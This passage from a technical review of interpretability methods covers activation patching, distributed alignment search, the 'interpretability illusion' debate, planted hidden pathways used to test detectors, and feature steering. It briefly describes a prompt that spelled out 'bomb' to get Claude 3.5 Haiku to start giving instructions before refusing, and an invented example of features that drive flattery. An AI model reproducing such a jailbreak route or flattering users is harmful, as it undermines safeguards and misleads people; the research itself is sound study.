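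The size of the change therefore affects which heads look important. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked all the heads in GPT-2 small by each experiment. The correlation between the rankings was 0.996 for subject-verb agreement, where the two prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, and 0.919 for IOI sentences with the names swapped. It fell to 0.509 for IOI when the spoiled prompts contained three different names. In GPT-2 medium, it was only 0.15 on that task. Restoring one name mover head in GPT-2 small to the spoiled run raised the logit difference by 2.58, but ablating it in the normal run lowered the difference by only 0.29.

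A large interaction can reflect how the network normally combines information, including the backup and self-repair described earlier, so it isn't a sign that the state is off-distribution. The closest possible donor isn't always the best choice. With swapped-name donors, an ablation ranking would leave all four of the IOI circuit's induction heads outside the top 26, because these heads respond to repetition that only the three-name prompts remove.

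### The same problem in neuroscience

Neuroscientists who stimulate or silence neurons also have to ask whether the resulting activity could occur naturally. Jazayeri and Afraz compare the brain to a clock. To find out what a cogwheel does, an experimenter should turn the whole wheel rather than push its atoms in random directions. In the same way, an on-manifold perturbation puts a group of neurons into a pattern it produces in normal behaviour. This still breaks the group's usual relationship with the rest of the brain, so the perturbation is off-manifold when the experimenter considers the other neurons too. Resampling a single component has the same problem.

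Random changes usually miss the normal patterns, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space lies mostly outside any given low-dimensional region. Jazayeri and Afraz argue that a null result from an off-manifold change is among the least informative, because the neurons may be irrelevant to the behaviour or the change may not have resembled the way they work. In mice, silencing a large part of the premotor cortex on one side of the brain did not affect the activity that prepares a movement, because the other side compensated. Silencing both sides severely disrupted that activity, even after researchers accounted for the greater volume of silenced tissue.

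A positive result can be informative even when the state is unnatural. Electrical stimulation of the primary visual cortex makes people see flashes unlike anything they normally see, so the activity is off-manifold. Yet strong stimulation still makes an animal turn its eyes towards the corresponding place. This suggests that the eye movement depends on only some features of normal activity, which the stimulation reproduces well enough. In another experiment, researchers stimulated single colour-sensitive cells in the human retina, which ordinary light doesn't do, and some participants saw colours they had never seen before. Jazayeri and Afraz point out that someone who began studying colour vision this way might have missed that it depends on three types of cell.

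## Right answers reached by a route the model does not normally use

Distance from normal activations is a poor guide to what an intervention does to the network. Grant and colleagues instead classify departures by their effect on later layers. They call a departure harmless if it doesn't affect later computation, and pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, meaning a unit, direction or group of units that is inactive on normal inputs but affects the output under the intervention. A pernicious departure can produce exactly the answer the experimenter predicted, and so seem to confirm a mechanism that the network doesn't use.

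### Departures that later layers ignore

When a layer multiplies an activation h by a weight matrix W, adding a vector v with Wv = 0 has no effect, because W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh. The vectors with this property make up the null-space of W. Grant and colleagues extend the idea from one matrix to any later computation ψ, which can be the whole rest of the network:

behavioural null-space = all v such that ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X

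A vector belongs to the behavioural null-space only if adding it to each activation in the set X leaves the output unchanged.

Whether such a departure is harmless depends on the claim being tested. Suppose a unit computes h1 + h2, and an intervention changes the inputs from (2, 2) to (5, −1). The unit still outputs 4, so the change is harmless for a claim about the unit's output, but it would undermine a claim that the two inputs contribute equally. Grant and colleagues conclude that no fixed list of harmless departures works for every claim. An experimenter may also move an activation within the null-space on purpose, to check that the network ignores changes in that space.

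A combination of activations that never normally occurs can be harmless. Suppose the later layers use a coordinate b only through its sign, and b tends to be large when a second coordinate a is large. One input gives a = 8 and b = 8, and another gives a = 2 and b = 2. Copying b from the second input into the first gives a = 8 and b = 2, which no normal input produces, but b is still positive, so the output doesn't change.

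### A silent unit that does the work

Grant and colleagues constructed a small example of a pernicious departure. A layer reads four numbers, h1 to h4, into three ReLU units:

unit 1 = max(0, 0.75·h1 + 0.25·h2 + 0.5·h4 − 0.5)

unit 2 = max(0, h2 − 0.5)

unit 3 = max(0, h1 + h2 − h3 − h4)

The network adds the three units and answers "class A" if the sum is above zero. Each class has two possible inputs. The average activation is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for class A and (0, 0, 1, 0.5) for class B, so the difference is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The experimenter adds this difference to the class B activations, as Marks and Tegmark did with true and false statements.

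| Input | h1 to h4 | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A2 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B1 | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B1 plus the difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B2 plus the difference | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both class B inputs now get the answer "class A", so the intervention has a 100% success rate. But on B1 the whole sum comes from unit 3, which is zero on all four normal inputs. On B2 the three units take exactly the values they have on A1, so everything after this layer is in a normal state. Even on B2, a claim about what feeds unit 1 would be unsafe, because half of the 0.5 it needs to reach its threshold comes from h4, which is zero on A1.

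To confirm that the departure caused the flip on B1, Grant and colleagues move the altered activation to the nearest point on the line between A1 and A2. Unit 3 then becomes inactive and the answer returns to class B. But the nearest point is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) for both altered inputs, so this check also rejects B2, even though B2 used a unit that class A normally uses. That point is the class A average, and the network doesn't classify it as A. As in the Mary and John network, the average falls in a gap between the natural values. Checking which units became active distinguishes B1 from B2 better than moving the activation back does.

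### Changes that appear only in other contexts

A hidden pathway can also be active without showing in the answers that the experimenter happens to test. Grant and colleagues call the result a dormant behavioural change: an intervention that looks harmless in one set of contexts and alters the behaviour in others. They extend the example with three possible answers and a number c that comes from the context:

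score for A = unit 1 + unit 2 + 0.5·unit 3

score for B = 0.25

score for C = unit 3 + c − 1

The highest score wins, and a tie goes to the earlier letter. On the altered B1, unit 3 is 0.5, so A and B both score 0.25 and C scores c − 0.5. The network gives the intended answer, A, until c passes 0.75, and C after that. On the four normal inputs, unit 3 is zero, and C can't win until c passes 1.25. An experimenter whose test prompts all have c near zero would see only the expected answer, but when c is between 0.75 and 1.25, the intervention produces an answer that no normal input would give.

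The same thing can happen with an ablation that changes nothing on the test prompts. No one can check every context, so Grant and colleagues recommend reporting any departure outside the null-space and repeating the intervention in varied contexts.

### How distributed alignment search finds a direction

The longest dispute about hidden pathways concerns distributed alignment search (DAS), which starts from a hypothesis written as a small causal model. For IOI, the hypothesis might be that the network computes whether the repeated name came first or second in the sentence and uses this to pick the other name. DAS then searches for a part of the activation that stores this variable.

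It multiplies the activation h by an invertible matrix W and reserves a few of the resulting coordinates for the variable. For a pair of inputs, a target and a source, it overwrites the target's reserved coordinates with the source's and converts the result back:

ĥ = W⁻¹ · ( (I − D)·W·h_target + D·W·h_source )

D is a diagonal matrix with ones for the reserved coordinates and zeros elsewhere. The causal model predicts how the answer should change if only this variable changed. Gradient descent adjusts W until the network gives the predicted answers, while the network's own weights stay fixed. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of new pairs on which the swap produces the predicted answer.

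If there is only one reserved coordinate, and it measures position along a unit vector v, the swap reduces to

ĥ = h_target + (v·h_source − v·h_target)·v

The direction's training rewards only right answers, so a direction that produces them through a pathway the network does not normally use scores as well as one the network relies on.

### An illusion in subspace patching

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen. Its example network turns a number x into three hidden numbers, (h1, h2, h3) = (x, 0, x), and outputs 2·h2 + h3, which equals x. The first, h1, varies with the input, but its outgoing weight is zero, so it is disconnected from the output. The second, h2, could change the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. Only h3 carries x to the output. The table shows the results of running the network on x = 1 and patching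 in values from x = 5.

| Direction patched | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| h1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| h1 and h2 in equal parts, (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the coordinate along the mixed direction is 1/√2 for x = 1 and 5/√2 for x = 5. The patch adds the difference, 4/√2, times the direction, which is (2, 2, 0). The coordinate varies with x because of h1, which the output ignores, but the patch affects the output through h2, which normally never varies. The output is as good as when h3 is patched, although h3 still holds its old value. Patching either h1 or h2 alone would not change the output.

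Both patches that work move the state off the line (x, 0, x), where all normal states lie. The patch along h3 uses the network's own mechanism, yet it lands farther from the line than the mixed patch does, at a distance of about 2.8 compared with about 2.4. Its departure from the line is in h1, where it has no effect.

Many directions in an MLP block's neuron activations have no effect on the block's output. In GPT-2 small, the block's output weights turn 3,072 neuron activations into a vector of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activations have no effect. If an earlier head writes a signal into the residual stream, the neurons will probably respond to it in some of those dimensions, even if the block passes on nothing useful.

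### The evidence from GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues tested this on IOI. The S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) send the name mover heads in layers 9 and 10 a signal that encodes the position of the repeated name. The MLP block of layer 8 sits between the two groups, but Wang and colleagues had found that it contributes little. Makelov and colleagues patched activations between pairs of sentences that differ only in which of the two names comes first. If a patch transfers the position signal, the model should switch to the wrong name.

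The metric is the fraction by which a patch reduces the logit difference between the right and wrong names. At 100% the model has no preference between them, and above 100% it prefers the wrong one.

| What the patch replaces | Reduction in logit difference | Answers that flip |
|---|---|---|
| all neurons of the layer 8 MLP block | −8% | 0% |
| one direction among those neurons, found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
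| only the part of that direction that the output weights read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| the whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| one direction in the residual stream, found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| only the part of that direction that the name movers read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing every neuron's activation slightly helped the model, while swapping one direction among the same neurons removed nearly half of its preference. Most of that effect disappeared when the null-space part of the direction, which can't affect the output by itself, was removed. The residual stream direction lost little of its effect in the same test. Its cosine similarity with the direction that most shifts the name movers' attention between the names was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 typically for two random directions.

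The tests used held-out names, objects and templates, so overfitting is an unlikely explanation. Makelov and colleagues even found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the MLP block's weights with random matrices. Random weights hold no learned mechanism, so this is the best evidence that one can infer little about what the block had learned from success at this site.

They found a similar pattern for facts in GPT-2 XL, where they trained one direction for each pair of prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". Patching along that direction often made the model answer with the other prompt's city, but patching the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect.

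This may explain why fact edits can work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact, as Hase and colleagues found. They used ROME, a method from Meng and colleagues that overwrites a fact with a small change to one MLP block's output weights. Makelov and colleagues showed that a ROME edit is roughly equivalent to intervening on one direction of the block's neurons. When they removed that direction's null-space part, the new answer gained less than a thousandth of the probability it could have gained. An edit may therefore work by creating a route through a block that normally plays no part in recalling the fact.

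### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Their main objection is that the null-space test can reject directions that everyone regards as genuine. In the three-number network, h3 is plainly the right direction. But the output weights are (0, 2, 1), and the part of h3's direction that lies along them is (0, 0.4, 0.2). When Wu and colleagues patch only along that part, the output rises from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5, so h3 keeps 20% of its effect and fails the test.

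The number depends on whether the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2) is rescaled. Its length is about 0.45, and patching along a direction requires a unit vector. Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that rescaling would make h3 look worse still. But rescaling changes the patched state to (1, 1.6, 1.8), which gives an output of exactly 5, so h3 passes. The mixed direction passes too, because the output weights read only one direction and the test reduces both candidates to it. Without rescaling, the mixed direction keeps 40% of its effect and so does better than h3. The test can't separate the two in this network with or without rescaling. It has more power in GPT-2 small, where the output weights read up to 768 directions.

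Their broader argument doesn't depend on that calculation. Normal activations vary within some region, and nothing in training makes this region perpendicular to the null-space of the next layer. So a direction along which normal activations vary will usually have a component in the null-space, and finding such a component is not a sign of a mistake.

Wu and colleagues also show that the network has more than one correct description. Take s = (h1 + h2)/√2 and t = (h2 − h1)/√2 as coordinates in place of h1 and h2. The output becomes

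√2·s + √2·t + h3 = x − x + x

In this description, the "illusory" direction s carries one copy of x, and t cancels it. The network's behaviour gives no reason to prefer the first description over the second. Makelov and colleagues accept this for the small network and call their distinction artificial in that case. But they argue that in a transformer the new coordinates would have to mix an MLP block's neurons with the residual stream. They also find it implausible that nearly every MLP block between two communicating heads would hold copies of the signal that cancel exactly.

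Wu and colleagues judge the experiments mainly by the 4.2% of answers that flipped. The model gets about 92% of the sentences right, and their own work with DAS on a larger model reached accuracies of around 85%, so they read 4.2% as a failure to find anything. They distrust the logit difference because it can shrink by half with no change in behaviour. For example, a patch that lowers the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 reduces the logit difference by about 50%.

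The arithmetic is correct, but GPT-2 small is rarely so undecided. Removing 46.7% of its typical logit difference cuts the odds for the right name from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that several components in this circuit usually share a signal, so three with an effect this large would flip the answer. The patch clearly had an effect, but it was too small to support a claim that the MLP block controls the choice of name.

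The criticism of the factual recall experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. The direction only had to make the model return the other prompt's answer, and many directions could do that. Wu and colleagues would instead train each direction on many facts and test it on others. The IOI experiment doesn't have this problem because it tested on new sentences.

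When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment, they got nearly the same results, with 70% accuracy for a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% for one in the MLP block. They traced the signal mainly to the layer's attention heads. Both groups therefore agree that the MLP block carries almost none of the position signal in normal use, but they disagree about how to describe a patch that makes it carry some. Wu and colleagues would call it an interesting fact about the network's latent structure. For someone who wants to know how the model normally completes the sentence, it is a wrong answer. The easiest safeguard is to patch the whole component as well. If patching the direction works but patching the whole component doesn't, the difference needs an explanation.

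### Training swaps to stay near normal activations

Grant and colleagues tried to prevent such cases by changing what DAS optimises. They use a counterfactual latent loss, which penalises swapped activations for being far from natural ones with the same meaning. Suppose a swap should produce an activation in which one variable has the value u and another the value w. The experimenter collects natural activations from inputs where the variables have these values and averages them into a target, h_CL. The penalty is

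L_CL = ½·|ĥ − h_CL|² − ½·cos(ĥ, h_CL)

where cos is the cosine similarity. Training minimises ε·L_CL plus the usual DAS loss, and the number ε sets the strength of the penalty. In a Llama-based model with 7 billion parameters, small values of ε brought the swapped activations closer to the natural ones without lowering the accuracy of the swaps.

A modified version applies the penalty only along the coordinates that DAS has reserved for variables, and can replace the usual loss. On the small artificial network, this version kept swapped activations closer to natural ones. Grant and colleagues also split the network's classes into a closely spaced group and a widely spaced one, learned the coordinates on one group and tested them on the other. The modified loss gave higher accuracy than the usual one. Over 30 training runs, the distance between swapped and natural activations explained 73%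 of the variance in accuracy on the other group.

The penalty shrinks both harmless and pernicious departures, and Grant and colleagues say that a small distance doesn't rule out a hidden pathway. The target is also an average, so the network may not treat it like the activations that were averaged. In the ReLU example, the target for class A would be (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), which the network assigns to class B. The penalty alone could pull the swap all the way to this target, but adding the usual DAS loss prevents that because the answers would then be wrong.

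### Planting hidden pathways

None of this settles how to recognise a wrong mechanism in a real model, where no one knows which successes are genuine. Liu and Chen, in their preprint of September 2026, created that knowledge by adding hidden pathways to four pretrained models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each pathway unit looks at the input to a later MLP layer at the last token and computes

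a = max(0, u·x − b)

where x is the normalised input, u a chosen direction, and b slightly more than the largest value of u·x on any benchmark prompt. The unit is thus zero on every benchmark prompt, and the model's answers there stay the same. If an intervention pushes u·x past b, the unit starts to affect the answer.

Liu and Chen tested interventions on pairs of prompts from two tasks, subject-verb agreement and continuing "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". An intervention on the subject or the last token succeeded if the model gave the answer for the other prompt in the pair. They then switched off the planted units and repeated the intervention. If the answer flipped back, the success had come through the wrong mechanism. They ran 1,405,500 interventions in all, including full patches, mean-difference shifts of various strengths and several kinds of DAS.

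There were four kinds of pathway. The first consisted of new units that are inactive on normal prompts. The second fed extra input into one existing neuron, and the third fed it into 64. The fourth and most difficult kind spread the input over 128 existing neurons and clipped each neuron's value to its normal range, so that only the combination of values was abnormal.

Liu and Chen scored each detector by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine one. A detector that guesses at random has an AUROC of 0.5.

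| Detector | Pathway visible in single neurons or units | Every neuron within its normal range |
|---|---|---|
| nearest-neighbour distance | 0.21 to 0.62 | 0.20 to 0.54 |
| local-PCA residual | 0.21 to 0.62 | 0.20 to 0.54 |
| harmlessness test of Grant and colleagues | 0.57 to 0.87 | 0.23 to 0.59 |
| clamping later neurons to their normal ranges | 0.82 to 1.00 | 0.39 to 0.94 |
| clamping after moving activations towards natural ones | 0.82 to 0.99 | 0.48 to 0.90 |

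On the pronoun task, the nearest-neighbour distance and the local-PCA residual scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model, worse than guessing, because the wrong-mechanism successes lay closer to the normal activations than the genuine ones did. Liu and Chen suggest that a small change can tip the answer through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger one. Over all interventions, including failed ones, the nearest-neighbour distance scored between 0.53 and 0.84 at finding those in which a pathway supplied most of the preference. However, researchers publish the successful interventions, and the distance failed on those.

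The harmlessness test isolates the part of the altered activation that lies outside the normal region, adds it to natural activations and checks whether the output changes. Its results varied widely between models and tasks.

### Testing what the answer depends on

Liu and Chen's own detector, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, looks at the layers after the intervention. For each neuron in the later MLP layers, they record its range on normal prompts that lead to the same answer. They repeat the intervention while holding every neuron within that range, and measure how much of the model's preference disappears:

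score = (preference before clamping − preference after) / (median preference on normal prompts)

The preference is the logit difference in favour of the answer that the intervention produced, and a negative score counts as zero. If the altered model favours "he" by 2, the clamped model favours "she" by 1, and the median is 3, the score is (2 + 1)/3 = 1.

The ReLU example shows why clamping can work where distance fails. On class A inputs, unit 3 is always 0 and unit 1 lies between 0 and 0.25. Clamping the altered B1 to these ranges sets unit 3 to 0, and the answer goes back to class B. Clamping the altered B2 changes nothing, because unit 1 is already within its range.

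The test scored 0.82 to 1.00 when the pathway showed up in single neurons or units. Liu and Chen treat these scores as a sanity check. For the new silent units, clamping sets the planted units to zero, which is almost the same operation that defined the correct label.

Clamping can't detect a pathway in which every neuron stays within its normal range, since there is nothing to clamp. On such pathways the test scored between 0.39 and 0.70 in the three larger models. Liu and Chen's second version first moves each layer's activation onto a flat approximation of the 30 nearest natural ones, which can remove an abnormal combination of values. That raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 in the Pythia models and for agreement in Qwen, but the pronoun task stayed near chance, at 0.48 in Qwen and 0.57 in GPT-2 small. They regard this case as unsolved.

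### What training does when a shortcut exists

On the pronoun task, Liu and Chen trained DAS directions in models with planted pathways that were visible in single neurons or units. Between 81% and 100% of the successful swaps got most of their effect from the planted pathway. On the agreement task, the share of such swaps was at most 7% in GPT-2 small, perhaps because that model's own agreement signal is strong, and ranged from 47% to 76% in Qwen.

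They also kept DAS from using the 32 directions in which the activations vary most and the direction it had found in the unmodified model. This should have removed most of the genuine signal. The restricted search still succeeded on 12% to 26% of the pronoun examples in GPT-2 small, and every success relied mainly on a planted pathway. Someone who saw only the accuracy might have reported a second representation of gender.

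In GPT-2 small, penalizing abnormal activations in the later layers largely stopped unrestricted DAS from relying on a pathway the model does not normally use. The share of successes that relied mainly on such a pathway fell from nearly all to under 5%, while the success rate on the pronoun task fell from 94–98% to 87–89%. With the penalty, restricted DAS also succeeded less often, but at least 92% of its remaining successes still went through the pathway. Liu and Chen haven't tried the penalty on the larger models.

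### Suspect successes in unmodified models

Liu and Chen then applied the clamping test to the four models without planted pathways. They counted a success as suspect if its score was above 1, meaning that abnormal activity supplied a preference larger than a typical normal one. At most 0.8% of successful full patches, mean-difference shifts and ordinary DAS swaps were suspect in GPT-2 small and the Pythia models, and none were in the matching Qwen runs.

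Restricted DAS had a higher rate of suspect successes in Qwen. On the agreement task, about 30% of its successes were suspect, with 49 of 154 when only one main direction was excluded and 47 of 155 when four were. On the pronoun task, the counts were 10 of 71 and 8 of 69. All the suspect successes came from swaps at the last token in layer 20. The same search in Pythia-6.9B, with one main direction excluded, had 2,232 successes across three tasks, none of them suspect. The gap between the Qwen rates and the 0.8% reflects both a different model and a more contrived kind of search, so the Qwen rates don't estimate how often ordinary patching goes wrong.

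The suspect swaps in Qwen pushed normally active neurons beyond their usual ranges and did not activate silent ones. The resulting activations were also 2.5 to 7 times as far from the normal region as those from full patches at the same location. Liu and Chen call these swaps candidates because, without a planted pathway to switch off, they can't check whether the model uses this computation on other text. The later layers may also have responded to the clamping itself, as they do to an ablation, which would inflate the score.

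The low figures for the other models also need careful interpretation. In the models with planted pathways, the same criterion caught 80% to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes when the pathway was visible in single neurons or units, but at most 2.6% when every neuron stayed in its normal range. The 0.8% is therefore good evidence against reliance on neurons far outside their normal ranges, but almost no evidence about abnormal combinations of normal values. Resampling and DAS are most likely to create such combinations.

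### What planted pathways can show about real models

Deliberately planting a pathway in a model gives a known answer for each intervention, so it can show that a detector fails. If a distance measure misses a planted pathway, no one should rely on it to find an unknown one. Planting can also show that training will use a shortcut that is easy to reach.

Liu and Chen's experiment can't show how common such shortcuts are, because the share of DAS successes that went through planted units depends on the settings they chose. They set each unit's threshold only 0.05 to 0.8 standard deviations beyond the largest normal value, and calibrated the output so that one further standard deviation shifts the logit difference by about 3, as much as GPT-2 small's whole preference on a typical IOI sentence. Real networks may contain no units with thresholds so close to the normal range and effects so strong,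 or they may contain many weaker pathways whose effects add up.

"Normal" is also defined narrowly here, because the thresholds and ranges come from templated prompts about kings and keys. A neuron outside its range on those prompts may be well within its range on ordinary text. Liu and Chen acknowledge that a broader sample would be a stricter reference. Their detector covers only MLP neurons at the last token, so it would miss a pathway through attention heads or other positions.

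The individual figures are noisy. When one GPT-2 configuration was rerun on a different graphics card, the number of wrong-mechanism successes fell from 246 of 1,024 to 66 of 853, and the AUROC of the harmlessness test fell by 0.21. The averages over many configurations are more reliable, and the distances performed poorly with all three random seeds used for each larger model.

All of these tests are meant for researchers who want to know how the model normally reaches its answer. Liu and Chen accept that abnormal computation may not matter if the claim is only that pushing activations along some direction is enough to control the output. Dormant changes are still a concern for control, though, because a push that works through a hidden pathway on the test prompts may have a different effect on other prompts.

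## Steering: what strong interventions can and cannot show

Where ablation takes something out of a network's activations, steering adds something, or amplifies what is already there, to see what the network can be made to do. In the simplest form, the experimenter adds a multiple of a direction to the activation h at one layer:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is a vector of length 1, and α sets the steering strength. As *The Eiffel Tower Llama* explains, v can come from the difference between the average activations on prompts that express a concept and on prompts that don't, or from a sparse autoencoder feature.

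In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, a large commercial model. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they strongly increased its activation, the model talked about the bridge. This shows that the feature's direction can make the model talk about the bridge, but it may not show whether the feature is what makes the model mention the bridge in an ordinary conversation.

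### Adding, multiplying and clamping

If f is the feature's value before the edit, the experimenter can steer with it in three ways:

adding: h′ = h + αv

multiplying by m: h′ = h + (m − 1)·f·v

clamping to c: h′ = h + (c − f)·v

Take a feature that never exceeds 10 on normal text and has the values 0, 2 and 8 on three successive tokens.

| Edit | New values on the three tokens |
|---|---|
| add 5 | 5, 7, 13 |
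| multiply by 5 | 0, 10, 40 |
| clamp to 5 | 5, 5, 5 |

Multiplying a feature's activation can't turn the feature on where it was off, and increases it most where it was already strong. Adding and clamping turn it on everywhere, including on tokens unrelated to the concept. Clamping to 5 keeps each value within the usual range, but a feature that is normally active on one token in a thousand may never be active on three consecutive tokens.

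Clamping a feature to 0 is the same as ablating it. Clamping it to a negative multiple gives it a value that an autoencoder feature never takes by itself.

### Units for the strength

A value of α means little until the experimenter compares it with something. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, set it relative to the average length of the model's activations, |ā|:

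α = r·|ā|

The steering vector v often has to be about as long as the activation, or longer, so r, the ratio of its length to the average activation's, is about 1 or more. Adding a vector this long also changes the rest of the activation, because layer normalisation rescales the sum before the next component reads it. If v is at right angles to an activation of average length, the original content shrinks to 1/√(1 + r²) of its former size.

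| r | Original content after rescaling |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 89% |
| 1 | 71% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 5 | 20% |

At r = 5, the next component's input is mostly the steering vector, and the information the model had computed about the prompt is at a fifth of its usual strength. We should therefore expect some loss of coherence regardless of what v represents.

The length of the push doesn't tell us whether the feature is within its natural range. If activations have an average length of 50 and α is 40, r is 0.8 for every feature. This push is at the edge of the range for a feature whose maximum on normal text is 40, but it is five times the maximum for a feature whose maximum is 8. A steering result should therefore give both r and the ratio of α to the feature's maximum on normal text.

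Many papers instead give the strength as a multiple of the feature's value on a particular prompt, which can mislead in either direction. If a feature's values go up to 8, ten times a value of 0.5 is 5, which is within its range, but ten times a value of 6 is 60, which is far outside it.

### Dose-response curves

A dose-response curve plots the behaviour against the steering strength. Usually, little changes at low strengths, the intended behaviour appears at intermediate strengths, and the model breaks down at high strengths. The curve is more useful when plotted with a second measure unrelated to the steered concept, which shows where general damage begins.

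Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) steered 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and politics. It added a constant along each feature's direction, at nine strengths from −20 to 20, and measured accuracy on two tests of general knowledge. Accuracy held up between −5 and 5 and fell sharply outside that range. The range was about the same for all 29 features, which suggests that the damage depends mostly on steering strength and much less on which concept the feature tracks.

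Within those limits, steering often had the expected effect. Raising a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%. But it also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a feature for immigration raised that share by only 3.9%. A feature that responds to discussions of gender bias raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. So even at moderate strengths, where the model can remain fluent, steering a feature can change behaviour that its label doesn't suggest.

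Anthropic's explanation is that its researchers chose the features by the text that activates them, and a feature that responds to a topic may not push the output towards it. The estimates are also noisy because they use ten sampled answers per question. The trade-off has held up in later models, including two Llama models that Luo and colleagues studied in 2026.

### The argument from "can be pushed" to "normally does"

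Suppose that someone multiplies a feature by ten, the model behaves in way B, and a paper concludes that the feature causes B. A sceptic can answer as follows:

1. Strong steering along v produces B.
2. The steered state never arises in normal use.
3. So the experiment shows that the weights can produce B from some state. It doesn't show that the feature causes B in normal use.

The sceptic claims only that the experiment leaves open whether the feature plays a part in B, because a network's behaviour in states that training never reached is weak evidence of how it behaves in states that training did reach. Either premise can fail in a particular case, and even if both hold, the conclusion matters only for some kinds of claim.

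### Did this direction produce the behaviour?

The first premise already assumes that v in particular caused B. Adding an equally long vector in another direction might also have produced B, especially if B is something a damaged model does anyway, such as repeating itself or ignoring an instruction.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku using a second network that rewrites its computation in terms of 30 million features. One prompt got the model to spell out the word "bomb" from the first letters of other words and then asked how to make one. The model wrote the word, began to give instructions, and refused only after finishing a sentence. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that when it began giving instructions, it had not yet connected the word with a request to make a bomb. To test this, they switched on a feature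 for making bombs just after the model wrote the word. Features for harmful requests became active, and the model could be made to refuse at once.

Steering with features that respond to the word "bomb" in more general contexts did not make refusal the most likely response at any strength tested, though it raised the probability of refusal from almost nothing to as much as 6%. So steering with just any bomb-related feature is not enough to make the model likely to refuse.

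The successful push was ten times the feature's value later in the same reply, where the model writes about making the bomb. That later value was roughly 80% of the feature's value when a user directly asks how to make a bomb, so the push was about eight times the value a direct request produces. The first premise is therefore well supported here, and the second probably holds too, at least for this kind of prompt.

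The study's other interventions were also often strong. Grant and colleagues cite it for multiplying features by up to 15 times, as their example of an experiment whose altered activations could be far from natural ones.

### Does the steered state really never occur?

It is hard to establish from a sample that a feature never passes a certain level. If it does so on one token in ten million, a sample of a million tokens will miss it about 90% of the time, but a model that processes a billion tokens will reach that level about a hundred times. People who try to break a model's safeguards also write text unlike anything in the sample. For a safety question, it may be enough that some prompt can push the feature to that level.

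A steered state can also be abnormal in ways that don't matter, because the later layers ignore the difference. Other abnormalities can make the result misleading even when v is the right direction, if the shift along it is too large. Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways in real models, and half of the planted units responded to directions along which normal activations vary most. Pushing too far along such a direction is enough to activate them. Their mean-difference shifts ran from 0.1 to 5 times the natural difference between the two classes, and some of those shifts produced the right answer through a planted unit.

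The path of an intervention, as well as its strength, can take activations away from their natural states. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) examined activations that encode the mean of a distribution, for means from 300 to 700, and found that they lie along a curve. Moving an activation in a straight line from one end to the other produced predictions that resembled none of these distributions, while moving it along the curve kept the predictions much closer to the target.

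### If the effect persists at natural strengths

A defender of the steering result can answer the sceptic by turning down the steering strength. In an example with invented numbers, two features each have a natural maximum of 10, and the model flatters the user in 20% of its replies.

| Feature clamped to | Flattering replies, feature P | Flattering replies, feature Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 20% |
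| 5 | 25% | 20% |
| 10 | 45% | 21% |
| 50 | 80% | 80% |
| 200 | incoherent | incoherent |

If an experiment reported only the result at 50, the two features would look the same. Feature P changes the behaviour throughout its natural range, so the sceptic's second premise no longer applies to it. Feature Q has no effect until its value is well beyond any that normal text produces.

Real results are often less clear-cut than feature P. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They suppressed a group of antonym features and added a group of synonym features taken from an English prompt, and the model gave a synonym in the right language each time. But they used six times the synonym features' natural value, which they call an "unnatural strength". In all three languages, the answer switched to a synonym at about four times the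 natural value.

One explanation is that the features they found are only part of the mechanism. If the network normally recognises a request for a synonym from five groups of features that contribute 1 each, and the output changes when the total reaches 4, then someone who has found only one group must multiply it by four. Lindsey and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from another experiment, on how the model decides whether it knows the answer to a question. The strengths they needed there were "quite high" compared with the natural values, which they take as a sign that they had captured only part of the mechanism.

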